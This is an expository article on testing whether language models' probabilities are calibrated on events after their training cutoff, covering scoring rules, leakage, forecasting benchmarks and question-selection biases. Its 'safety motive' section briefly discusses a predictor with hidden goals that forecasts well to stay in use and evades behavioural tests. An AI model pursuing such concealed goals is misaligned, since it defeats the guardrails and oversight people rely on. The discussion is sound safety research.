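# Calibration of language model probabilities on events after the training cutoff

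## What it means for a language model's forecasts to be calibrated

A forecaster is calibrated if events happen about as often as the forecaster's probabilities imply. For example, about 70% of the events given a 70% chance should happen. Meteorologists have checked rain forecasts this way for more than seventy years. Researchers now run the same check on large language models, which requires events that took place after a model's training data ended.

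A language model computes a probability for every token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next in a text. Developers train the model on a large collection of web pages, books and code, adjusting it to give a higher probability to the token that actually came next. A model with only this training is a base model. Before release, developers usually train it further to follow instructions, please human raters or earn rewards for right answers, and the result is a tuned model. The collection of text stops at some date. The stated cutoff is the date the developer announces, though the model's knowledge may end somewhat earlier or later.

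A model that predicts text could also be useful for predicting events, because text depends on the world. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) compares the training data to the view from a camera. Events happen, people write about them, some of the writing reaches the internet, and a developer's software collects part of it. To predict what this camera will show, a capable model needs some representation of the events behind the writing. It is less clear whether that representation extends to the period after the training data ends, and Hubinger and colleagues doubted that it did in the models of early 2023.

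### Calibration, sharpness and two scores

A forecast can be calibrated and still be nearly useless. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, examined ten rain forecasts from the US Weather Bureau. It rained on three of the ten occasions. Someone who knew the climate well but couldn't tell wet occasions from dry ones would forecast a 30% chance of rain every time. Those forecasts would be perfectly calibrated, because it rained 30% of the time, but they wouldn't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella.

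The constant forecast lacks sharpness, which is how far forecasts move from the base rate (here the 0.3 share of occasions with rain) towards 0 or 1. Meteorologists call the base-rate forecast "climatology", and Gneiting, Raftery and colleagues measure sharpness against it in *Verifying probabilistic forecasts*. In *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007) point out that calibration depends on both forecasts and outcomes, while sharpness depends only on the forecasts, so we can tell that a forecast of 0.95 is sharp before knowing whether it rains. The paper recommends making forecasts as sharp as possible subject to calibration.

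Two scores reward both properties at once. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the forecast $p$ and the outcome $y$, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i-y_i)^2$$

Lower scores are better. The constant forecast of 0.3 scores 0.49 on each of the three wet occasions and 0.09 on each of the seven dry ones, an average of 0.21. The Bureau's real forecasts scored 0.095. Brier's own figures, 0.42 and 0.19, are twice as large because he added the error for "no rain" to the error for "rain". The log score is the negative logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. With natural logarithms, the constant forecast averages 0.61.

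Both scores are strictly proper, a result that *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) credits to Brier and to the statistician I. J. Good. This means that a forecaster gets the best expected score only by reporting an honest probability. For the Brier score the proof takes one line. If the forecaster believes $q$ and writes $p$, the expected score is

$$q(1-p)^2+(1-q)p^2=(p-q)^2+q(1-q)$$

and only the first term depends on what the forecaster writes. It vanishes at $p=q$. Someone who believes 0.7 and writes 1 to look decisive expects a score of 0.30 instead of 0.21. The log score is harsher on this kind of bravado. A forecast of 0.99 for an event that fails to happen costs 0.98 on the Brier scale and 4.6 on the log scale, and a forecast of 1 costs 1 and infinity.

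The leftover term $q(1-q)$ is also the Brier score of a forecaster who always gives the correct base rate. It is 0.25 when half the questions resolve yes and 0.0475 when 5% do. A Brier score of 0.10 may therefore be excellent or poor, depending on the questions.

Neither score measures calibration alone. Both also reflect discrimination, which is how well forecasts distinguish events that happen from those that do not, and separating the two takes a further step. Brier looked at calibration directly by grouping a longer series of 85 rain forecasts by stated probability. When the forecasters had given 80% or more, it rained about half the time. Their forecasts were informative, because rain was much rarer when they gave low probabilities, but a user would have had to lower the high probabilities to make them usable.

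Judging forecasts by calibration alone can also rank a better forecaster below a worse one. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, imagine a conclave of 100 cardinals and 100 questions, each asking whether a particular cardinal will become pope. A forecaster who gives each cardinal 1% is perfectly calibrated. A better-informed forecaster gives 10% to each of five front-runners, one of whom wins, and 0.5% to each of the others. Of this forecaster's predictions, 20% of those at 10% come true and none of those at 0.5% do, so the forecaster looks less well calibrated. But the Brier score improves from 0.0099 to about 0.0085, and the log score from 0.056 to 0.032. The calibration looks worse partly because the sample is small. With five forecasts and only one pope, the observed frequency can only be 0% or 20%, so it cannot match the 10% forecast.

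### Remembering and forecasting

Testing calibration on questions whose answers are already on record measures how well a model's probabilities match the accuracy of its recall. Suppose an evaluator asks for the probability that France won the men's football World Cup in 2018. Reports of the final occur throughout the training text, so a good model will give a probability close to 1. For the winner of a regional league in the same year, it may give its answer a probability of only 0.4. If 40% of such answers are right, the model is calibrated in a useful sense, but its uncertainty is about a settled fact, and a better memory would remove it.

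Even perfect recall of the training data would not settle the outcome of an event after the cutoff, because no document in the data records it. A good probability has to come from base rates, causes already at work at the cutoff, and some estimate of how often things change. There is no particular reason to expect a model that recognizes the limits of its memory to also estimate these probabilities well.

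Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, gave nine models about 470 resolved questions from the forecasting platform Metaculus. Some had resolved before the earliest of the models' training cutoffs and the rest after the latest. The models' average Brier score was 0.11 on the earlier questions and 0.24 on the later ones, where answering 0.5 to everything would score 0.25. Human forecasters on the platform scored 0.232 and 0.243 in the first two weeks of each question, so the later questions were only slightly harder. An evaluator with only the earlier questions would have concluded that the models were far better forecasters than people.

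Li and colleagues instructed Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model with a training cutoff of January 2025, to use only information from before 2023. When asked whether any new country would join NATO in 2023, it gave a probability of 1.00 and listed the parliaments that had ratified. This was not a forecast, because the outcome was settled before the model's cutoff. When asked whether a country would sign the Artemis Accords, an agreement on space exploration, in June 2025, it reasoned from a pace of about one signature a month, which implies a chance of $1-e^{-1}\approx 0.63$ of at least one, and gave 0.67. No country signed, but 0.67 was still a reasonable forecast.

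The gap is sometimes smaller. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) reports that on prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes, every Claude model in the study had Brier scores within 0.03 of each other before and after the cutoff. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did slightly better afterwards, at 0.186 against 0.196. Memory mainly affected results on heavily traded markets, which were no harder than obscure ones before the cutoff but became harder after it. This seems compatible with the Metaculus result if most markets concern matters too minor to appear much in the training text. The size of the distortion therefore depends on the questions, and an evaluator cannot estimate it from the cutoff alone.

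### Three dates for one question

A forecasting test has to keep track of what information was available when. Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, write the task as

$$\hat{\pi}=\hat{P}(Z=1\mid I_t),\qquad t<\tau$$

where $Z$ is 1 if the question resolves yes, $t$ is the forecast date, $\tau$ is the resolution date and $I_t$ is the information available before $t$. With a language model there is a third date, the cutoff, and it normally falls before $t$.

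As a hypothetical example, someone could ask Llama 3.3, a Meta model with a stated cutoff of December 2023, whether a certain central bank will lower its main interest rate by 30 June 2024.

| Date | Role | What it fixes |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2023 | Cutoff | The end of the training data |
| 1 March 2024 | Forecast date | The end of the information that the forecast may use |
| 30 June 2024 | Resolution date | The day on which the question settles as yes or no |

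The model's staleness is the time from cutoff to forecast date, here 61 days, and the horizon is the time from forecast date to resolution date, here 121 days. *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (2026) follows this pattern with Llama 3.3 and three other models. To be cautious, it places the cutoff on December 31 and requires a margin of 31 days before a question is eligible. The prompt contains the question, its resolution criteria and the forecast date, and the model returns one probability. If that probability were 0.6 and the bank lowered its rate, the forecast would score 0.16 on the Brier scale and 0.51 on the log scale. The evaluator could judge calibration only after collecting many forecasts near 0.6 and counting how many came true.

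In March 2024 a human forecaster would have had two months of news that the model's training data lack. Missing that news makes the model's forecasts less sharp, but they can still be calibrated if the model keeps its probabilities closer to the base rate. Current tests often involve much longer gaps. *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts* (2026) tests models with stated cutoffs between mid 2024 and early 2025 on forecasting questions that close from 1 September 2026 onwards.

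The test takes place on a separate day from all three dates. Years after the bank's decision, an evaluator can ask Llama 3.3 the interest-rate question and score the answer within seconds. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) notes that tests of human forecasters have to wait for the outcome, sometimes for years, while a model with a known cutoff can be tested on questions that have already resolved. This method works only if no information from after the forecast date reaches the model. Any route by which such information gets through is leakage, and unrestricted internet access is the most obvious.

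### Two kinds of probability

An evaluator can get a probability for the interest-rate question from a model in two ways. The first is to ask for a number, and the model writes "60%". This is a stated probability. Because it is generated as text, habits of rounding or phrasing in the training data may shape it. The second is to compute a likelihood-based probability from the probabilities that the model assigns to text describing each outcome. For example, if the model gives 0.5 to "lowered" as the next word in a news report about the bank, and then 0.8 to "rates", the phrase "lowered rates" has a probability of 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4.

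Dixon (2026), in *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities*, separates the number a model prints, the probability of a phrase and the probability of a state of the world, and warns against treating any one of them as another. In a medical example, the model assigns 0.45 to "urgent review" and 0.15 to "immediate escalation" under one prompt, and 0.20 and 0.40 under a reworded prompt with the same information. The most likely phrase changes, but the combined probability stays at 0.60. Because this total still describes language, Dixon would compare such totals with known cases before reading them as the chance that the patient is an urgent case. In the example, this correction lowers the figure to 0.51.

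A language model may also treat text about the future as fiction, in which case its probabilities for such text may reflect what a novelist would write more than what will happen. When Hubinger and colleagues asked a version of GPT-3.5 whether newspaper excerpts were authentic, it often answered no if the date was later than 2022, even when it had answered yes to the same excerpt with an earlier date. They took this as weak evidence that the model was treating text from the future as fiction.

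### The safety motive

Some safety researchers hope to get useful work from AI systems that only predict, rather than pursue goals of their own. Hubinger and colleagues suggest giving a powerful model the opening of a research paper, for example, and using its prediction of how capable humans would continue it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" without goals. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) develop the predictor at its centre. The predictor is meant to be honest in the sense of "calibrated, fair, and non-strategic", which means that its answers depend on its prior assumptions, design and data, and not on the effects those answers will have. It would also act as a guardrail by estimating the chance that releasing an answer or taking an action causes a given harm. The surrounding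 software would block the answer or action if that estimate was too high, so the guardrail can only be as reliable as the predictor's probabilities.

Events after the cutoff offer one of the few outside checks on such a system. Nobody can look up what an imaginary team of researchers would have written, but the results of elections and interest-rate decisions become known, and the training data cannot have contained them. A model that is poorly calibrated on these events is unfit for the role, whatever the cause. Poor calibration would not make it dishonest, because honesty in Bengio and colleagues' sense allows for mistakes.

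Calibration is an average over many forecasts, but Bengio and colleagues worry more about rare, confident falsehoods. A predictor could be right about thousands of elections and prices and still understate the danger in the few cases that matter. Good calibration also does not show why a model predicts well. A system with hidden goals could predict well because accurate predictions keep it in use, and Hubinger and colleagues accept that no purely behavioural test can rule this out. Bengio and colleagues argue that their training method makes such a dangerous predictor improbable, but they do not claim that it rules out a hidden goal-seeking process inside the model. Hubinger and colleagues also consider it plausible, but uncertain, that a model is still a predictor after training on human ratings, rather than an agent that produces whatever earns a high rating.

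## Choosing between live and retrospective evaluation

An evaluator can test a new model's calibration by waiting for open questions to resolve or by using questions that have already resolved. Evaluators can choose from four designs, and the quicker ones generally protect less against leakage.

### Four designs

In a live evaluation, the evaluator records the forecasts before the outcomes exist. Neither the training data nor a web search can supply those outcomes, so good calibration has to come from forecasting. This requires the event itself to be in the future, not just its announcement. Last month's unemployment rate, for example, is fixed before the statistics office publishes it, and part of the answer may be in the news. A live result applies to the whole combination of model, prompt and search tools, so an evaluator who later thinks of a better prompt has to collect new forecasts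 and wait again.

A retrospective evaluation can test a frozen model on questions that resolved after its training cutoff. This shows how well calibrated the model is on events it has not seen, provided the cutoff is right. It may be wrong because published cutoffs are usually estimated from the dates of the training text, and because later rounds of training can add newer facts (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025, *ForecastBench*). The usable period is also short. If a model's cutoff was nine months ago, no one-year question that opened since then has reached its closing date, and the few that have resolved did so early, which biases the sample. Question sets also become useless for newer models once those models' cutoffs pass the last resolution date. Karger and colleagues give the example of a set whose questions resolved between June 2023 and January 2024.

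Scores on questions from before the cutoff don't measure forecasting ability, even when the model is told to ignore what it knows. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, was certain about NATO's new member despite an instruction to use only older information. Such questions are almost unlimited in supply, though, and are still useful for rehearsal, such as checking that a prompt reliably produces a number that the scoring software can read.

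The last design is to train a new model only on text from before a chosen date, such as the end of 2015, so that any later event can be used as a test question. Researchers can then score ten-year forecasts immediately. Later information may still leak into the training data, because some web pages carry wrong dates and people edit old articles. The larger limitation is that the specially trained model's calibration may not carry over to the commercial models people rely on, which are usually much larger because training from scratch is expensive.

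| Design | Leakage risk | Waiting time | Cost | Number of questions | Can it test a new model at once? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live | Very low | A week to several years | Repeated rounds and upkeep | Hundreds per round | It can collect forecasts, but not score them |
| Retrospective, after the cutoff | Moderate | None | Low | Up to thousands, fewer for newer models | Yes, at short horizons |
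| Retrospective, before the cutoff, with instructed ignorance | Severe | None | Low | Almost unlimited | Yes, but the scores mostly reflect memory |
| Model trained on text up to a chosen date | Low if the document dates are right | Training time only | High | Almost unlimited, including long horizons | No, it needs its own model |

### ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, an automated live evaluation. In the design that Karger and colleagues published, software collects questions every night from nine sources. "Market questions" come from four platforms where people forecast or bet (Metaculus, Manifold, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative). The software makes "dataset questions" by filling in templates with data from the other five: ACLED (conflicts and protests), FRED and DBnomics (economic data), Yahoo! Finance, and Wikipedia. An example is whether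 the number of protests in Niger will rise by at least 10%.

The institute releases a set of questions every two weeks, and teams entering models have 24 hours to return forecasts. Each market question needs one probability, while each dataset question needs eight, for dates 7, 30, 90, 180 and 365 days ahead and 3, 5 and 10 years ahead. The original sets had 1,000 questions, half of which combined two others and asked for the probability of every combination of answers. The ForecastBench team (2025) put the total at about 11,250 forecasts per model per round. In *How well can large language models predict the future?*, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger describe a 2025 redesign that reduced each round to 250 market questions and 250 dataset questions.

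When a dataset question reaches its resolution date, the software scores the forecast against the latest data. Market questions may stay open for years, so the original design gives them a provisional score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the platform's crowd forecast from the previous day. If a model's forecast is 0.6 and the crowd's was 0.7, the provisional score is 0.01. Once the question resolves, the ordinary Brier score replaces the provisional one.

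Models that enter in different months answer different questions, so their raw Brier scores are hard to compare. The redesign therefore adjusts each score for the difficulty of the question. For market questions, it estimates difficulty from the market's own Brier score, and for dataset questions, it fits a statistical model with one term for each question and one for each forecaster. The institute also publishes the results as an index, whose reference point can move. According to *The Copier Line*, an analysis from August 2026, such a move lowered the index for superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments) by 4.7 points in four months, although their adjusted score hadn't changed. Someone studying calibration can avoid both the difficulty adjustment and the index by comparing the individual forecasts, which the institute releases, with the outcomes.

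Bastani and colleagues keep two leaderboards. The baseline leaderboard tests models without tools or added news, and is the better guide to a model's own calibration. The tournament leaderboard accepts any system, including combinations of models with search, and shows entrants the current market forecast, which some models copy.

A new model can appear on ForecastBench's tournament leaderboard only after 50 days. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026), a preliminary leaderboard lists a model once at least 225 of its dataset questions have resolved, typically after about ten days. For autumn 2026, the institute planned to update the dataset questions, run a new round of superforecasts (the last was in 2024) and add quantile questions.

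The quantile questions could matter most for calibration. ForecastBench had used only yes-or-no questions, whereas a quantile question asks for a value that the outcome has a given chance of falling below. For example, a model that puts the 90% quantile of next year's inflation at 4% is giving a 90% chance that inflation will be below 4%. If the model is well calibrated, about 90% of outcomes will fall below its 90% quantiles and about 10% below its 10% quantiles. Checking these proportions would expose a model that gives sensible probabilities for yes-or-no events but ranges that are much too narrow.

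### Metaculus FutureEval

FutureEval is a series of tournaments for forecasting bots, which are programs that gather information about a question, pass it to one or more language models and submit a forecast. Metaculus holds the main tournament three times a year. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) lists 274 bots in the summer round, for which Metaculus (2026) had announced plans for 300 to 500 questions and a $50,000 prize pool. The spring round ended with 173 bots and 297 scored questions. Ten professional forecasters also answered 99 of those questions.

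Metaculus writes some questions for the tournament and takes others from its main site. They cover subjects from elections to car deliveries and ask for a yes-or-no probability, a choice among several options or a distribution over numbers. Each bot researches the question and submits a forecast without seeing what the professionals have written. Most questions resolve within a few months. In the first season, described in Metaculus' *Comparing Forecasting Track Records for AI Benchmarking* (2024), each question stayed open for 24 hours and the bot's final forecast counted. Metaculus still doesn't require bots to update their forecasts.

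The tournament uses "spot peer scores". Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* defines a spot score as one that counts only the forecast standing at a specified time. A peer score compares a forecaster's log score with the scores of others on the same question. In the simplest case, where two sides answer a yes-or-no question and give the actual outcome probabilities $p_a$ and $p_b$, the score of side $a$ is

$$100\,\ln\frac{p_a}{p_b}$$

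If a bot gave a probability of 0.8 to what happened and a professional gave 0.7, the bot scores about +13. Metaculus ranks bots by the sum of their scores so that a bot cannot win by getting lucky on a few questions. To compare bots with professionals, it combines the ten best bots into a team and takes the median of their probabilities on yes-or-no questions.

In summer 2026 this team averaged −0.26 against the professionals, a difference far too small to be statistically significant. Peer scores measure which team's forecasts were closer to the outcomes, and a bias that both teams share cancels out, so the near-tie is not evidence of good calibration. If both teams gave 80% to events that happen 60% of the time, the score would be zero.

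The winning bots are also poor evidence about the language models inside them. Metaculus' *FutureEval* reports that most winners average several forecasts, correct the result for calibration and then keep it between a minimum and a maximum. A reliability curve for such a bot would partly reflect its builder's corrections. Metaculus also runs its own bots, 65 of them in spring 2026, with one fixed prompt, which allows a cleaner comparison between models. But Metaculus tells each model in the prompt that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo, which will tend to lower its probabilities of change whether or not they were too high.

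### When the answers arrive too late

A model may be retired before a live test of its long-range forecasts ends. ForecastBench's ten-year questions from 2025 resolve in 2035. Successors can also arrive much sooner. In spring 2026, the best of Metaculus's own bots used OpenAI's GPT-5.1, and its successor, GPT-5.2, was already competing in the same round. Results for a retired model can still show how models of that generation handled long horizons. But they are weak evidence about the current model if its developer has changed the training, and tuning in particular can alter calibration.

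Keeping the old model available only partly helps, because a forecasting system also depends on other services. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) wanted to test a leading system from earlier that year but could not rebuild it, because the news service it used had withdrawn the necessary access (*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*).

The simplest remedy is to ask about the near future. Metaculus runs MiniBench, a series of two-week tournaments with about 60 automated questions each, and the preliminary ForecastBench leaderboard uses the same approach. Short horizons give quick results but can hide errors that grow with time. Suppose a swimming record has a 10% annual rate of being broken and a model estimates the rate at 20%. The table gives the chance that the record is broken, assuming the rate stays constant.

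| Horizon | True chance | Model's forecast | Expected addition to the Brier score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 30 days | 0.8% | 1.6% | 0.00007 |
| 5 years | 39% | 63% | 0.057 |

A mistaken belief that makes a five-year forecast 24 percentage points too high can have so small an effect at 30 days that an evaluator would need thousands of similar questions to detect it. Short-term questions also tend to have nearly certain outcomes, so few forecasts fall in the middle of the reliability curve. And questions that resolve in the same week may all be affected by a single shock, such as a fall in the stock market, in which case 200 of them provide much less evidence than 200 independent questions.

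Provisional scoring against market prices lets long-running questions be used before they resolve. If the price $m$ is the true chance of the event, a forecast $p$ has an expected Brier score of $(p-m)^2 + m(1-m)$. The provisional score is only the first term. The second term doesn't depend on the forecast, so on any one question the provisional score ranks models in the same order as the expected final score. But omitting the second term makes scores on open questions look too good. For example, a forecast of 0.6 against a price of 0.7 has a provisional score of 0.01 and an expected final score of 0.22. An average that mixes open and resolved questions can therefore change just because more questions have resolved.

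For calibration, the more serious weakness of provisional scores is that they use the market price in place of the outcome, so they measure agreement with the market. Suppose a market prices a class of unlikely events at 10% and 5% of them happen. A model that forecasts 5% is perfectly calibrated, yet it gets a provisional penalty of 0.0025 on each question, while a model that copies the price gets none. Provisional scores are a reasonable substitute for final scores where the market is well calibrated, but nobody can yet confirm that for questions that resolve many years from now.

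### Consistency checks

Logical consistency can be tested without any outcomes or prices. If a forecaster gives 0.5 to one candidate winning an election and 0.7 to somebody else winning, the probabilities add up to 1.2 and at least one is wrong. A trader could sell the forecaster a bet on each, collect $1.20 for the pair, and pay out exactly $1 whoever won. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues turn this guaranteed profit into a measure of inconsistency. For a statement $x$ and its negation, with forecasts $F(x)$ and $F(\neg x)$, the measure is

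$$-2\ln\left(\sqrt{F(x)\,(1-F(\neg x))}+\sqrt{(1-F(x))\,F(\neg x)}\right)$$

The inconsistency score is zero when the forecasts for an event and its negation add up to 1. For forecasts of 0.5 and 0.6, it is about 0.01, the threshold chosen for failing a check. For 0.89 and 0.01, which also miss a total of 1 by 0.1, it is about 0.057, because the score gives more weight to errors when probabilities are near 0 or 1.

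The paper uses ten checks of this kind. One tests whether rewording a question changes the answer. The conditional check takes the model's probabilities for $P$, for $Q$ given $P$, and for both together, and tests whether the first two multiply to give the third. The researchers applied the checks to about a dozen combinations of models and prompts from 2024. They used 242 questions from Metaculus and Manifold and 1,000 that a language model had written from news articles, all of which resolved between May and August 2024. Failures were common. OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the better reasoning models at the time, failed 58% of the negation checks on the platform questions.

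They then compared each forecaster's inconsistency with its Brier score. A positive correlation means that less consistent forecasters were also less accurate. For the conditional check, the correlation was 0.92 on the platform questions and 0.71 on the news questions. For all ten checks combined, it ranged from 0.49 to 0.85, depending on the questions and the measure. Some checks were much less informative. The negation check, for example, had a correlation of 0.60 on the platform questions and −0.36 on the news questions. The researchers acknowledge that better models may simply be both more consistent and more accurate, but general ability doesn't seem to explain all of the correlation. Error rates on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, had correlations of only 0.55 and 0.38 with the same Brier scores.

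These results are encouraging for ranking forecasters, but they do not show that consistency predicts calibration, because the Brier score also reflects discrimination and the paper does not report a separate correlation with calibration. A forecaster can be consistent and still poorly calibrated. For example, a forecaster with perfectly coherent beliefs about a place where it rains on 60% of days would pass all ten checks if used in a place where it rains on 30%, but its forecasts would be 30 percentage points too high on average. A forecaster that answers 50% to everything passes the negation and rewording checks, although it fails the conditional check because 0.5 × 0.5 is not 0.5.

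The researchers built a forecaster that corrected its own inconsistencies. It became more consistent on the checks used for the correction, but its Brier scores did not reliably improve. Training a model to pass the checks could therefore make them useless as a warning of poor forecasts.

For longer horizons, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues made a benchmark of 3,000 consistency checks from 900 questions that resolve no later than 2028. Evaluators can run any new model on it and get a consistency score immediately. If they also keep the individual probabilities, they can score those when the questions resolve and find out whether consistency predicts accuracy, or calibration, over several years. The existing correlations come from questions that resolved over a single summer.

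### Choosing by the time available

An evaluator with one week should run a retrospective test with web search turned off, using questions that resolved some margin after the model's stated cutoff. Dataset questions are the best source for a very new model, because software can generate hundreds from the few months available. The evaluator should report which forecast horizons the test covers and not apply the result to longer ones. Consistency checks can be run in the same week to find faults, but they don't measure calibration. Storing the model's forecasts on open questions, including some that resolve years later, also takes little effort, and nobody can collect those forecasts honestly afterwards.

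With three months available, an evaluator should take the main result from a live test at horizons of 7, 30 and perhaps 90 days, spread over several rounds so that one eventful week does not dominate. The number of questions matters more for measuring calibration than for ranking models. Measuring how often 70% forecasts come true, to within five percentage points with 95% confidence, requires about 320 independent questions forecast at 70%. One season of FutureEval has roughly that many questions across all probabilities. Six rounds of ForecastBench have 1,500 dataset questions, though many have correlated outcomes. The evaluator should also repeat the one-week retrospective test and compare its results with the live results at matching horizons. If live calibration is clearly worse on similar questions, leakage is a likely cause, and the retrospective figure should not be used.

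An evaluator with two years can collect live forecasts at horizons of up to a year or more, but the model that made the first forecasts will probably be out of date by the end. If the decision concerns that particular model, the evaluator should base it on the quarterly test and revise it later if the longer results differ. It is better to use the two years to enter each new model in the same programme of questions and see whether calibration at 30 days predicts calibration at a year across several generations. For horizons beyond two years, the evaluator should add a model trained on text up to a much earlier date, and treat its results as evidence about the method until live forecasts from current models begin to resolve.

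## Selecting and resolving the questions

A calibration result depends on which questions the evaluator asks and how they are resolved. The same model can look well calibrated on one set of questions and biased on another, because the way evaluators collect questions affects how often the answer is yes.

### Where questions come from

Prediction markets are the largest source of questions. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* drew its 3,000 questions from more than 600,000 resolved markets on Polymarket. Traders open markets on things they like to bet on, so some topics are overrepresented. Of the 914 Polymarket questions in ForecastBench's question bank, 468 were about sport, according to a table in Paleka, Goel and colleagues. Topic also has a large effect on scores. Claude Opus 4.1 had a Brier score of 0.123 on Polymarket's weather questions and 0.205 on its sports questions, while the largest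 gap between two Claude models compared on the same questions was 0.009.

Nel (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, took 300 questions from Kalshi, a regulated American exchange, with at most two from any recurring series so that daily repeats of one market would not dominate. Of these, 40% resolved yes, but the share was 21% for the 24 election questions and 60% for the 30 about companies. A model that leans towards yes would therefore look worse on a set with more election questions.

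Forecasting platforms and tournaments word their questions more carefully and cover other subjects. Science and technology was the largest category among ForecastBench's 722 Metaculus questions. Evaluators often keep only the popular questions. *Introducing FORECAST* (Yuan, Ding and Vlachos, 2025) required at least 100 human forecasts for each of its 2,256 Metaculus questions. Such rules remove poor questions, but Paleka, Goel and colleagues found that on Manifold they also remove sensible questions that resolved too quickly to attract attention.

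Questions made by filling templates from data series are easy to produce and precise, but repetitive. Paleka, Goel and colleagues' table lists 6,402 questions in ForecastBench's bank, of which 3,220 came from ACLED, the conflict database. Every ACLED question follows one of two templates. One asks whether a country will have more events of some kind, such as protests, over 30 days than its recent average, and the other asks whether it will have more than ten times that average. In an average over the whole bank, just over half the weight would go to predictions of these monthly counts.

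ForecastBench's published design avoids this imbalance by drawing an equal number of questions from each source (Karger et al.). But the imbalance can return in the analysis, because each dataset question has several resolution dates. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) sampled 200 market questions and 200 dataset questions from two rounds, which gave 200 market outcomes and 591 dataset outcomes. If these were pooled in a single reliability curve, about three quarters of the outcomes would come from dataset questions. *Distilling Temporal Search and Reasoning* (2026) dropped market questions from its ForecastBench sample, partly because only 27 were available. Its ForecastBench score therefore provides no evidence about forecasts of elections or court cases.

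A language model can also write questions from news articles. In *Are LLMs Prescient?*, Dai, Teehan and Ren (2024) generated questions about events that had already happened. Their software picked six articles for each day from 2020 to 2024, and a model wrote questions that each article answered, including 16,783 true-or-false questions. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) generated questions about events in the following three months, before anyone knew the answers, using news articles and company forecasts as a starting point. Their software drafted 14,073 questions and kept 1,499 after checking for ambiguity, triviality and whether software could later find the answer.

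Some evaluators choose the share of yes answers themselves. *Hindcast* (2026) began with 7,913 Polymarket markets, looked for those that Reddit users had discussed beforehand, and then selected for equal numbers of yes and no answers, which left 216 markets.

| Question set | Source | Share resolving yes |
|---|---|---:|
| *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, later questions | Polymarket | about 32% |
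| Nel | Kalshi | 40% |
| *Hindcast* | Polymarket, balanced | 49% |
| Metaculus, as reported by Bosse and colleagues | Platform users and staff | about 30% |
| Dai and colleagues | News, written afterwards | about 50%, by design |
| Bosse and colleagues | News, written in advance | 29% |

Balancing the number of "yes" and "no" questions makes accuracy easier to interpret, but it distorts calibration. Suppose a third of a platform's questions resolve yes, and an evaluator discards half of the "no" questions at random to get an even split. Among the questions that a good forecaster put at 20%, there was one yes for every four noes, but now there is one for every two. 33% of these questions now resolve yes, so the forecasts look far too low. Counting each remaining "no" question twice would correct this, provided the evaluator recorded how many were discarded.

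### Questions that resolve early

A question that asks whether something will happen by a certain date can resolve yes on any day before the deadline but can resolve no only at the deadline. The questions that have resolved so far will therefore include too many yeses.

As an example, suppose an evaluator opens 1,000 questions on the same day, and each event has a 20% chance of happening by its deadline. Half of the deadlines are six months away and half are two years away. If the events are spread evenly over time, the results after six months look like this:

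| Deadline | Resolved yes | Resolved no | Still open |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Six months | 100 | 400 | 0 |
| Two years | 25 | 0 | 475 |
| All questions | 125 | 400 | 475 |

Of the 525 resolved questions, 125 (24%) resolved yes, so a forecaster who correctly gave every event a 20% chance would seem to have forecast too low. Counting the open questions as no would cause a larger error by lowering the share to 12.5%. The evaluator has to drop all the two-year questions, including the 25 that have already resolved yes, to recover the true 20% rate.

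Lehmann (2025), in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, simulated 100,000 events and a forecaster who knew each one's exact probability. Whenever some deadlines were still in the future, this forecaster's probabilities appeared too low. Lehmann then examined 2,018 resolved Metaculus questions. Only 35 had deadlines after the day he collected the data, but including them raised the observed frequency of yes by 1.47 percentage points for a given forecast.

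The same bias can hide a model's tendency to give probabilities that are too high. In the example above, a model that gave every event 24% would look perfectly calibrated. Language models may well have this tendency. The five model combinations that Bosse and colleagues tested gave average probabilities between 37% and 42% on questions of which 29% resolved yes.

The direction of the bias depends on the wording. A question such as "Will the ceasefire last until December?" can resolve no early but yes only at the end, so the early results lean towards no. Questions about elections and scheduled data releases mostly avoid this bias because the date of the outcome is known in advance.

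Lehmann's remedy is to keep only questions whose scheduled resolution date had passed when the evaluator collected the data. This can mean a long wait, as with his example of 30-year earthquake forecasts for California, which were published in 2008 and can't be properly scored until 2038. If forecasters had given a probability for each year, the evaluator could have scored the years that had already passed. Without yearly forecasts, the evaluator has to assume how the risk is spread over time. If the monthly risk is constant, a 20% chance over two years implies about 5.4% over the first six months, which the evaluator can compare with the 25 early yeses among 500 questions, or 5%. This comparison tests the constant-risk assumption as well as the forecaster.

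### When knowing that a question has resolved gives the answer away

The perfect forecaster in Lehmann's simulation had no information about which questions would end up in the sample. In a retrospective test, a model may be able to infer this. Paleka, Goel and colleagues give the example of a question asked in 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100, an age she would have reached in 2026. A model tested on this question in 2025 can use the fact that the evaluator already has the answer to infer that it is no, because the question would still be open if she were alive.

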